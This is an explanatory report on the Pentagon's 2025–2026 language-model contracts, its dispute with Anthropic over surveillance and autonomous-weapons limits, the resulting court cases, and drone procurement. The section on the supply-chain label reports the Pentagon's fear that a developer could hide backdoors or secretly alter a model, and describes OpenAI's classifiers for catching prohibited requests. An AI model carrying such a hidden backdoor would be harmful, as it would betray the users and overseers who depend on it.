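In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon arranged to buy four families of language models: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok. The known sums involved are small. OpenAI has since won access to the Pentagon's classified networks, and more than two million people have used the department's own chatbot service in a single week. The Pentagon has also banned Claude and defended the ban in two courts.

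### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, for a combined maximum of $800 million. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's covered only unclassified work, as Tom's Hardware notes.

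The Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling, under a prototype agreement of the "other transaction" type, according to its contract notice. It may have obligated more later. If it treated the other three companies the same way, the four agreements began with about $8 million in total.

The military also uses language models outside these agreements. Anthropic says it has supported the military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company with models on the government's classified networks. It reached those networks through a partnership with Palantir. It later offered Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other companies' platforms. When a command uses Claude inside Maven, the Pentagon pays Palantir or a cloud company, and Anthropic gets an undisclosed share.

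### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the use of Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person directing them. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits. The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years and, after 18 months of vetting, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

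The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new chatbot service. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

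Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do such work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Anthropic objected to surveillance because, Amodei argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency that had promised to obey the law could still buy commercial records of where people's phones have been, and a language model could help turn millions of those records into a profile of each person.

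The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, put this most clearly when it objected to "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. No commander could sensibly do that during an attack, though the problem would arise only for the two prohibited uses.

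Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the access the Pentagon wanted. If it refused, he threatened to either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies for national defense, to make it provide Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to the military or essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying it "cannot in good conscience" agree.

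At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and added that no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have prohibited SpaceX's deal to rent processors to Anthropic.

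The first strikes on Iran came less than ten hours after Trump's post. News organizations soon reported that US forces had used Claude, through Maven, in the strikes. This didn't violate the president's order, because the phase-out period had just begun, but it showed how hard it would be to stop using Claude quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report from early March that Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

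This is hard to reconcile with Cameron Stanley's court statement that Grok played a part in the strikes of the first four days. Grok may have run on a network that Bloomberg's sources did not count. Otherwise, Claude probably did much of the work.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. It published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the next day and added stronger language on 2 March. The account quotes the main clauses but gives no price.

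The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", so OpenAI accepted the principle that Anthropic had refused. It nevertheless says it has three "red lines", and that the contract protects them:

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract prohibits | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Cases in which no rule requires human control |
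| Mass domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Information about Americans collected unintentionally |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The weapons clause is the weakest of these because it adds little to what Pentagon policy already prohibits. The Pentagon directive it cites, number 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons but requires testing, senior review for some weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

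OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs and can update its own safety software around them, including classifiers that detect prohibited requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the cloud-only rule excludes. That argument works for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less reassuring about a model in a data center that picks targets for weapons that stay connected.

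OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. The published clauses give a date only for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023. They give none for the surveillance laws or the general reference to "Department policy", so this protection depends on unpublished text or on how a court would read the contract.

The surveillance terms improved after criticism. The first version banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. The March amendment bans deliberate tracking and covers purchased data, whose omission had worried Anthropic. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

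Amodei, the harshest critic, called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo dated 27 February, which The Information later published. He also described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as "just straight up lies". He wrote the memo before the March amendment, about a competitor that had just won the work. Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy too, and about 70 signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

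OpenAI claims that its contract has better safeguards than Anthropic's did. The claim has some merit on enforcement, because OpenAI's classifiers might catch a violation, while Anthropic had no means of noticing one. But OpenAI's prohibitions are narrower than Anthropic's were. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not get the supply chain label.

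### The "supply chain risk" label

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to CTV News. The Pentagon relied on a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a national security system, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that new versions might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

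Anthropic answered the technical claims with evidence that the government did not rebut. The company cannot open, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a future model before delivering it.

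That fear has some basis, because developers shape a model's behavior in training and testers may miss something a developer wanted to hide. But it applies to any supplier, and OpenAI keeps more control than Anthropic had, since it can update its safety software while the military is using the models. If a supplier's ability to interfere were the main problem, OpenAI's agreement should have worried the Pentagon more. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and had not quarreled with the department in public. These differences seem to explain the Pentagon's choice better than the technical risk does.

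The government's behavior also weakens its case. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the California case.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, under the 2018 law, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the dispute went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

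Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allows. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but she objected to the wider punishment, above all the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

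The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". The Iran war therefore helped the Pentagon keep the ban in force.

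On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

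The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and stops several civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) calls a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

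### Replacing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Three months into that period, officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). At the end of September Huamani described the ruling as allowing the Pentagon to "continue" removing them, so the department seems to have missed its deadline. Lin's suspension of some of the orders may have slowed the removal.

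The Pentagon has not published the cost of the change. Some of the expense fell on contractors that had built Claude into their own products. Changing models can mean rewriting a product's software instructions and retesting it for security and accuracy. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that some had to redesign products to keep their military contracts.

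OpenAI benefited most clearly, moving from unclassified work to classified networks on the day Anthropic lost its place. Google and xAI gained a chance to compete for the same work. Nobody has published how much money shifted to these companies, and the Pentagon had planned to use all four companies' models before the dispute. In one documented switch, on the civilian side, a company with a multimillion-dollar yearly contract with Anthropic chose a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

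### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon employees get access to language models through GenAI.mil, a website where they can use commercial chatbots for sensitive but unclassified work. The department opened it in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only major commercial model on the site for almost nine months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, and that the dispute with Anthropic derailed the plan to include Claude.

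*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, went through months of security testing before its release. The Pentagon says it is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Employees can set up a custom version for a task they repeat often, such as filling in travel forms. These are office tasks, unlike the targeting work that caused the dispute.

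Its use has grown quickly:

| Date | Reported users |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week |

The first two figures are from Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, the third from Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and the last from Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. They may not measure the same thing. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but Kelley's figure two weeks later appears to include everyone who had ever used the service, and Constantin's may too. The September figure is the most informative because it covers a fixed period. About two-thirds of the people with access used the service that week, although some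 may have been only curious about ChatGPT and Grok, which were added three weeks earlier.

The Pentagon has not published what it pays for GenAI.mil. The closest public prices come from the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could buy Google's Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency, and OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. The Pentagon may well pay more because it needs stricter security. Companies charge prices this low to get customers used to a product, and a supplier with two million regular users can ask for more when the agreement is renewed.

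### Google and the cloud companies

The Pentagon has also made agreements for classified work with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and others, but has not given their dollar value. Hegseth's January order covers all contracts for AI services, so these agreements presumably include the "any lawful use" language. Google's agreement completes a long reversal since the company withdrew from Project Maven.

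These companies sell different things. Google has its own leading model and its own cloud. Microsoft and Amazon mainly provide secure data centers, in which the Pentagon can run models from several developers. Nvidia makes the processors and also publishes models that customers can run on their own machines.

Payments for computing can easily exceed payments for the models, and they are harder to identify as AI spending. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a cloud contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, more than eleven times the total for the four 2025 model agreements. Commands use the contract for ordinary data storage as well as AI, so an order to rent processors for a language model may look like any other cloud purchase.

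Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon some protection against another dispute like the one with Anthropic. An official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". The Pentagon has more choice among language models than among planning programs or rockets.

### How small the sums are for a model maker

OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million, the ceiling of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, in about a day and a half, and the $2 million that the Pentagon obligated at signing in about 20 minutes.

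The classified agreement and GenAI.mil would have to be very large to make the Pentagon a major source of OpenAI's revenue. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month, an ordinary consumer price, for each of two million GenAI.mil users, it would spend $480 million a year. Even if OpenAI received all of that instead of sharing it with Google and SpaceX, it would be about 1% of OpenAI's revenue. By contrast, the US government provides at least a third of Palantir's revenue.

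Anthropic told the court that the government's orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", although its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Nearly all of the threatened revenue came from other customers, including companies that sell to the military and feared losing that business if they kept using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the orders.

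Anthropic's loss depended on how far the ban reached. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. Hegseth's earlier post had set no such limit. The Pentagon spends too little on language models to be a major customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, but an order to its contractors could have cost Anthropic many times what the department was paying it.

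## What does the Pentagon buy from Anduril and other makers of autonomous weapons?

Most of the drones, boats and aircraft that the Pentagon buys as "autonomous systems" can steer themselves for part of a mission, but a person chooses the target, either before launch or while watching a video feed. Few attack without a person directing them, and Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in weapons that do.

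Anduril is the best-known supplier. Palmer Luckey founded it in 2017, after creating the virtual-reality company Oculus, and he also helps lead a Pentagon study of future warfare. Anduril makes several of the products described below, and dozens of smaller firms compete with it.

### What the companies sell

One-way attack drones fly into a target and explode. The smallest kind are called first-person view (FPV) drones because the operator wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The startup Neros sold the Marine Corps about 8,000 of them for $17 million, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. A person normally steers an FPV drone the whole way, but some models can finish the attack on their own. With one drone from the British firm Skycutter, the operator marks a target up to a kilometer away, and a tracking camera guides the drone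 to it even if jamming cuts the radio link.

Anduril's Bolt-M drone fits in a backpack and can fly about 20 kilometers. The Marine Corps is paying $23.9 million for more than 600 of them, or just under $40,000 each, according to DroneXL (2026), a news site about drones. Software flies the Bolt-M, and the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage it and when to strike.

LUCAS, the cheap attack drone that US forces used against Iran, costs $35,000. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed-136. DroneXL (2026) reports that US forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February, the opening day of Operation Epic Fury, against command posts, air defenses and missile sites. A drone like this flies itself to a location that people enter before launch, so it is better suited to fixed targets than moving ones.

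The uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters cost far more. The Air Force's early estimates put each jet at about $25 million to $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. Anduril and General Atomics built the first two designs. Each jet flies itself, while a pilot in a nearby fighter assigns its tasks and decides whether it may use weapons.

Uncrewed boats, such as Saronic's 24-foot Corsair, can follow a route and avoid other vessels without help. An operator sets the mission and can supervise several boats at once.

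Defenses against drones include jammers, guns and interceptors. One interceptor, Anduril's Anvil, rams small drones at close to 200 miles an hour. Software usually finds and follows the incoming drone, and a person approves the shot. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first days of the war, and one attack in Kuwait on 1 March killed six American troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026).

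Typical prices for boats and counter-drone systems are harder to establish, but a Pentagon announcement from November gives an upper limit. According to the announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), the department delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command in 2026 for about $782 million. If each attack drone cost $35,000, the drones cost about $46 million in total, which leaves about $736 million for both the vessels and the counter-drone systems. The average vessel therefore cost less than about $7.4 million, and the average counter-drone system less than about $31,000.

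Software connects all this equipment. Anduril's Lattice combines data from radars, cameras and microphones into one picture, and it can control groups of drones in the air, at sea and on land. Shield AI's Hivemind, a competing product, pilots aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons should also cover software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets by itself. The proposal makes sense because a drone with little autonomy of its own can be part of a highly autonomous system if software chooses its targets.

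### Sixteen drones or one cruise missile?

The Pentagon says cheap drones turn the "cost-exchange ratio" in America's favor. A simple calculation shows when that is true.

Suppose US forces want to destroy a radar truck parked in the open, and one hit from either a Tomahawk cruise missile or a LUCAS drone would wreck it. Assume a Tomahawk costs $2.5 million and has an 80% chance of hitting the truck, while a LUCAS costs $35,000 and has only a 10% chance because it is slow and easier to shoot down. Assume also that losing one drone doesn't affect the others' chances.

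Each drone then has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that all 16 fail is 0.9 to the 16th power, or about 19%. A salvo of 16 therefore has an 81% chance of at least one hit, slightly better than the missile, and costs $560,000, less than a quarter of the missile's price.

The result depends heavily on how many drones get through:

| Chance that each drone hits | Drones needed to match the missile | Cost of the salvo |
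|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | $280,000 |
| 10% | 16 | $560,000 |
| 5% | 32 | $1.12 million |
| 2% | 80 | $2.8 million |

On these assumptions, the drones are cheaper unless the defenders stop about 98% of them. Even unsuccessful drones can be useful, because the defenders may use up expensive interceptors on them.

The weakest assumption is that the drones succeed or fail independently. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation could send all 16 off course at once, and then adding more would barely help. LUCAS also carries a much smaller warhead than a Tomahawk, roughly 18 kilograms compared with about 450, so it could wreck a truck but not a deep bunker. The Pentagon therefore needs both weapons, and cheap drones let it save cruise missiles for the targets that require them.

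### Anduril's $20 billion agreement

On 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war, the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Headlines reported that ceiling as the agreement's value, but Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president, told reporters, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle".

The Army's $20 billion deal with Anduril is an enterprise agreement like Palantir's, according to Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026). It runs for five years, and the Army can extend it to March 2036. Any federal agency can place orders under it. Fortune (2026) reports that it combines 120 to 130 existing orders, so not all of the spending under it will be new.

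The first order was worth $87 million, or 0.4% of the ceiling. It was for Lattice, which the Pentagon's counter-drone task force chose to connect its sensors and interceptors. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, said tests and a visit to Ukraine had convinced him that a common control system was necessary. To reach the ceiling, later orders would have to average about $2 billion a year, as much as Anduril's revenue in 2025.

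Anduril's contract ceiling is double Palantir's, but the Army has committed very little money so far. The ceiling therefore doesn't support DroneXL's claim that the Army is betting twice as much on Anduril. DroneXL argues more convincingly that busy officials will often choose Anduril's counter-drone system because it is easier to buy. An office can now order it from a price list, while buying a rival's may require a new contract.

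Other companies' known awards are much smaller:

| Company | Buyer and product | Stated value | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeroVironment | Army, Switchblade attack drones (2024) | $990 million | Ceiling over five years |
| Perennial Autonomy | Counter-drone task force, attack and interceptor drones (2026) | $500 million | Ceiling |
| Saronic | Navy, Corsair boats (2025) | $392 million | Maximum value of a production agreement |
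| Anduril | Marine Corps, Bolt-M attack drones | $23.9 million | Price of more than 600 drones |
| Neros | Marine Corps, FPV drones | $17 million | Price of about 8,000 drones |

The table leaves out SpektreWorks because the value of its LUCAS orders isn't clear. If all 1,300 attack drones delivered to Central Command were LUCAS, they would have cost about $46 million, roughly as much as 18 Tomahawks at the price assumed above.

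Shield AI depends more on software. The Air Force picked its Hivemind software to fly Anduril's version of the uncrewed jet, so a large order for that jet would help both companies. Shield AI also has a 2024 contract worth up to $198 million to fly V-BAT surveillance drones for the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon.

### DAWG and the new drone office

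The Pentagon has changed the way it buys drones twice in three years. In 2023 it started Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years but fell short. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then took over the work. DAWG's funding was roughly $226 million, according to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, before the request to raise it to $54.6 billion.

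On 29 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put DAWG and the counter-drone task force under a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. Hegseth wrote in the memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year and that the United States had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale".

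The manager can change the drone budgets that the Army, Navy and Air Force propose, tell their contracting offices to handle drone purchases first, and decide when a design is ready for mass production. He also oversees operational tests and can stop the military from fielding a system that isn't ready. These powers cover small and medium drones, most uncrewed boats, uncrewed ground vehicles, counter-drone equipment and the software that controls swarms. Hegseth excluded the Pentagon's largest acquisition programs and did not list larger aircraft, so the Air Force still appears to control the uncrewed jets.

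Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, holds the job. His office delivered the $782 million in equipment to Central Command. The counter-drone systems came through the task force, so DAWG's purchases were probably among the 1,300 attack drones and 100 vessels.

### The Drone Dominance competitions

The Drone Dominance Program, which is already buying drones, is much smaller than the $53.6 billion budget line also called Drone Dominance. The program is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy small attack drones through a series of competitions, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. About $1 billion of that comes from the 2025 reconciliation law, so the current stopgap shouldn't interrupt the program.

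The Pentagon calls each competition a Gauntlet. Companies bring their drones to a military base, where soldiers and other operators fly them on realistic missions and score them. The companies with the best scores receive orders, and a public leaderboard shows the results. According to the Drone Dominance Program's website, a company that loses can enter a later round. This is faster than the usual process, in which the military writes detailed requirements and may wait years for a product.

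| Round | When | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1 | February–March 2026 | 30,000 planned |
| Gauntlet 2 | August–September 2026 | About 60,000 planned |
| Gauntlet 2.5, for "bomber" drones | Planned for October 2026 | Not stated |
| Gauntlet 3 | About six months after Gauntlet 2 | Not stated |
| Gauntlet 4 | About six months after Gauntlet 3 | Up to 150,000 |

The Pentagon invited 25 companies to the first round of its Drone Dominance Program, and 11 won places on the leaderboard. Skycutter came first, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). For the second round, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying event. Perennial Autonomy then won the long-range contest and Neros won the close-combat contest, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

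The program has become less ambitious since it began. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years and cut the price of each from $5,000 to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. In early 2026, West (2026) testified to the Senate that the goal was more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. By June, the target price was about $3,000. The Pentagon may therefore get about 40% fewer drones than it first planned, at a price about 30% above the original target.

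Even so, the sums are small for the Pentagon. At $5,000 each, 30,000 drones cost $150 million, about as much as 60 Tomahawks at the assumed price.

### Can the companies deliver?

The companies that won the first round were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the competition, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, or 60%, according to the program's order tracker on 25 August (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

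Only three of the 11 companies had finished:

| Company | Ordered | Delivered by 25 August |
|---|---|---|
| Neros | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Ukrainian Defense Drones | 2,000 | 2,000, awaiting inspection |
| Griffon Aerospace | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| The other eight | About 16,000 | About 7,100 |

The last row is the total minus the first three rows, assuming that the total excludes a bonus order for 2,000 more drones that Neros won for finishing early.

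In June the Pentagon said it had ordered 30,000 drones, but the tracker showed only 20,000 at the time, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Part of the gap arose because Napatree, the third-place company, had not received an order. By late August, the companies had delivered 45% of the 30,000.

Roblin thinks the most likely cause of the delays is a shortage of parts. Russia and Ukraine build millions of FPV drones a year with cheap Chinese components, which US law bars the military from using. American and European suppliers don't yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. The Pentagon knew this and wanted its orders to encourage new factories, so it planned for some delay. But the shortage limits nearly every drone maker, so finding more of them won't solve it.

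Perennial Autonomy shows how hard it can be to judge these firms from public records. It replaced Napatree in the first round and had delivered none of that round's drones by late August, but three weeks later it was the top long-range winner in the second round. It had also supplied many other drones directly to military units. The change of company may have caused errors in the tracker.

The first-round winners delivered an average of about 2,400 drones a month. If the second round has the same four-and-a-half-month schedule, its winners will need to deliver more than 13,000 a month. Some factories have surely sped up since the spring, but a fivefold increase would be difficult while parts are scarce.

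The drones have improved. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of them flew 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 designs tested at long range reached 15 kilometers. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the qualifying event had already removed weaker designs, but the gain is still large for about six months. Operators flew 1,858 flights in the second round, so the results are based on more than a few demonstrations.

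Drone boats have had more serious problems. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen running Anduril's Lattice software stopped in the water during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025. Reuters reported that in another test that summer, a Saronic boat stalled and another company's boat ran into it. Anduril says failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. That is a reasonable defense for prototypes, since it is much better to find faults in an exercise than in a war, but a weaker one once the Navy is buying boats in quantity.

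Production is still far below that of other countries at war. Central Command received 1,300 attack drones in about ten months, fewer than Iran launched in the war's first days.

### Project Agincourt and the proposed command

Hegseth also wants a military headquarters devoted to these weapons. In April he told the House Armed Services Committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", which would have been part of an existing combatant command. On 30 September he instead announced AutoWarCom, a full combatant command with a four-star commander (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

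AutoWarCom would have "service-like authorities", similar to those of Special Operations Command. Most combatant commands direct operations with people and equipment that the Army, Navy and other services provide. Special Operations Command is the main exception, because it has its own budget and can buy its own equipment. *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying AutoWarCom would have "directed manpower, budget, acquisition authorities". The same headquarters could then write the requirements for a drone, buy it, train people to use it and change the design after seeing it in combat.

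Hegseth gave Ukraine as his reason. He said its lesson was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. That is a good argument for letting engineers and frontline units work together closely, but it less clearly supports a new four-star headquarters, which could add another layer of staff between them.

The services are already reorganizing. Each will set up its own branch of AutoWarCom, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in a 1 October memo, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Hegseth also wants new military job categories so that soldiers can make a career of operating robots.

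Project Agincourt is the team preparing the new command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger, heavily armored French army. West leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who previously developed drones and uncrewed boats for special operations. In an open letter in October, they promised to move buying decisions and money closer to frontline units. They will judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a solution that the military can produce in quantity, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They will also need results from combat or tests, because speed doesn't show whether a solution worked.

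The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a one-page memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser set out the timetable:

- By 4 December 2026: send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics
- By 31 December: consult Congress on the powers to buy equipment and act like a service
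- By 7 January 2027: send President Trump a nominee for commander
- By 1 October 2027: have the command ready for its first operations

Congress has to authorize a new combatant command. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved one for autonomous systems in its version of the defense authorization act, months before Hegseth's speech, so the idea has support outside the administration. But by 7 December, Congress had not passed that bill or any other that would create the command. Appropriators would also have to fund the command's purchases.

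West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth has already delegated many of them. Under the June memo, West can shape the services' drone budgets and direct their purchases without a new command. If Congress refuses, the Pentagon would go without the four-star headquarters and probably its independent budget, but West's office could keep buying drones with whatever money Congress provides.

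## How much of the money has gone to these companies?

By October 2026, some analysts were writing as if the newer companies had already received the war spending. Heffernan (2026) wrote in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, an article for investors dated 28 October, that "the defence money has gone to Palantir, SpaceX, OpenAI and the autonomy makers".

If "the defence money" means what the Pentagon has committed to pay, the claim is wrong. In fiscal 2025, the latest year with complete records, SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril together received about $0.70 of every $100 in Pentagon contracts, while five traditional contractors received about $33. The claim is closer to true for investors' money, which has gone into these companies much faster than the Pentagon's has.

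### The share prices

Heffernan argued largely from stock prices, which he said "already show where the money in this war has gone". He compared closing prices on 27 February, the day before the war began, with those on 27 October. Palantir had risen 44.9% and the chip maker Nvidia 23.0%, while Northrop Grumman had fallen 23.9% and L3Harris 28.8%.

Heffernan's figure for Palantir is right. Motley Fool's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR) Share Price and News* (2026) gives a closing price of $137.19 before the war, so a rise of 44.9% would take the shares to about $199. That is consistent with *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Shares Climb 4.7%* (Hupp, 2026), which reports a close of $192.60 on 20 October and a price of about $202 the next day. The only source here for the falls at Northrop Grumman and L3Harris is Heffernan's article, which cites closing prices from Yahoo Finance.

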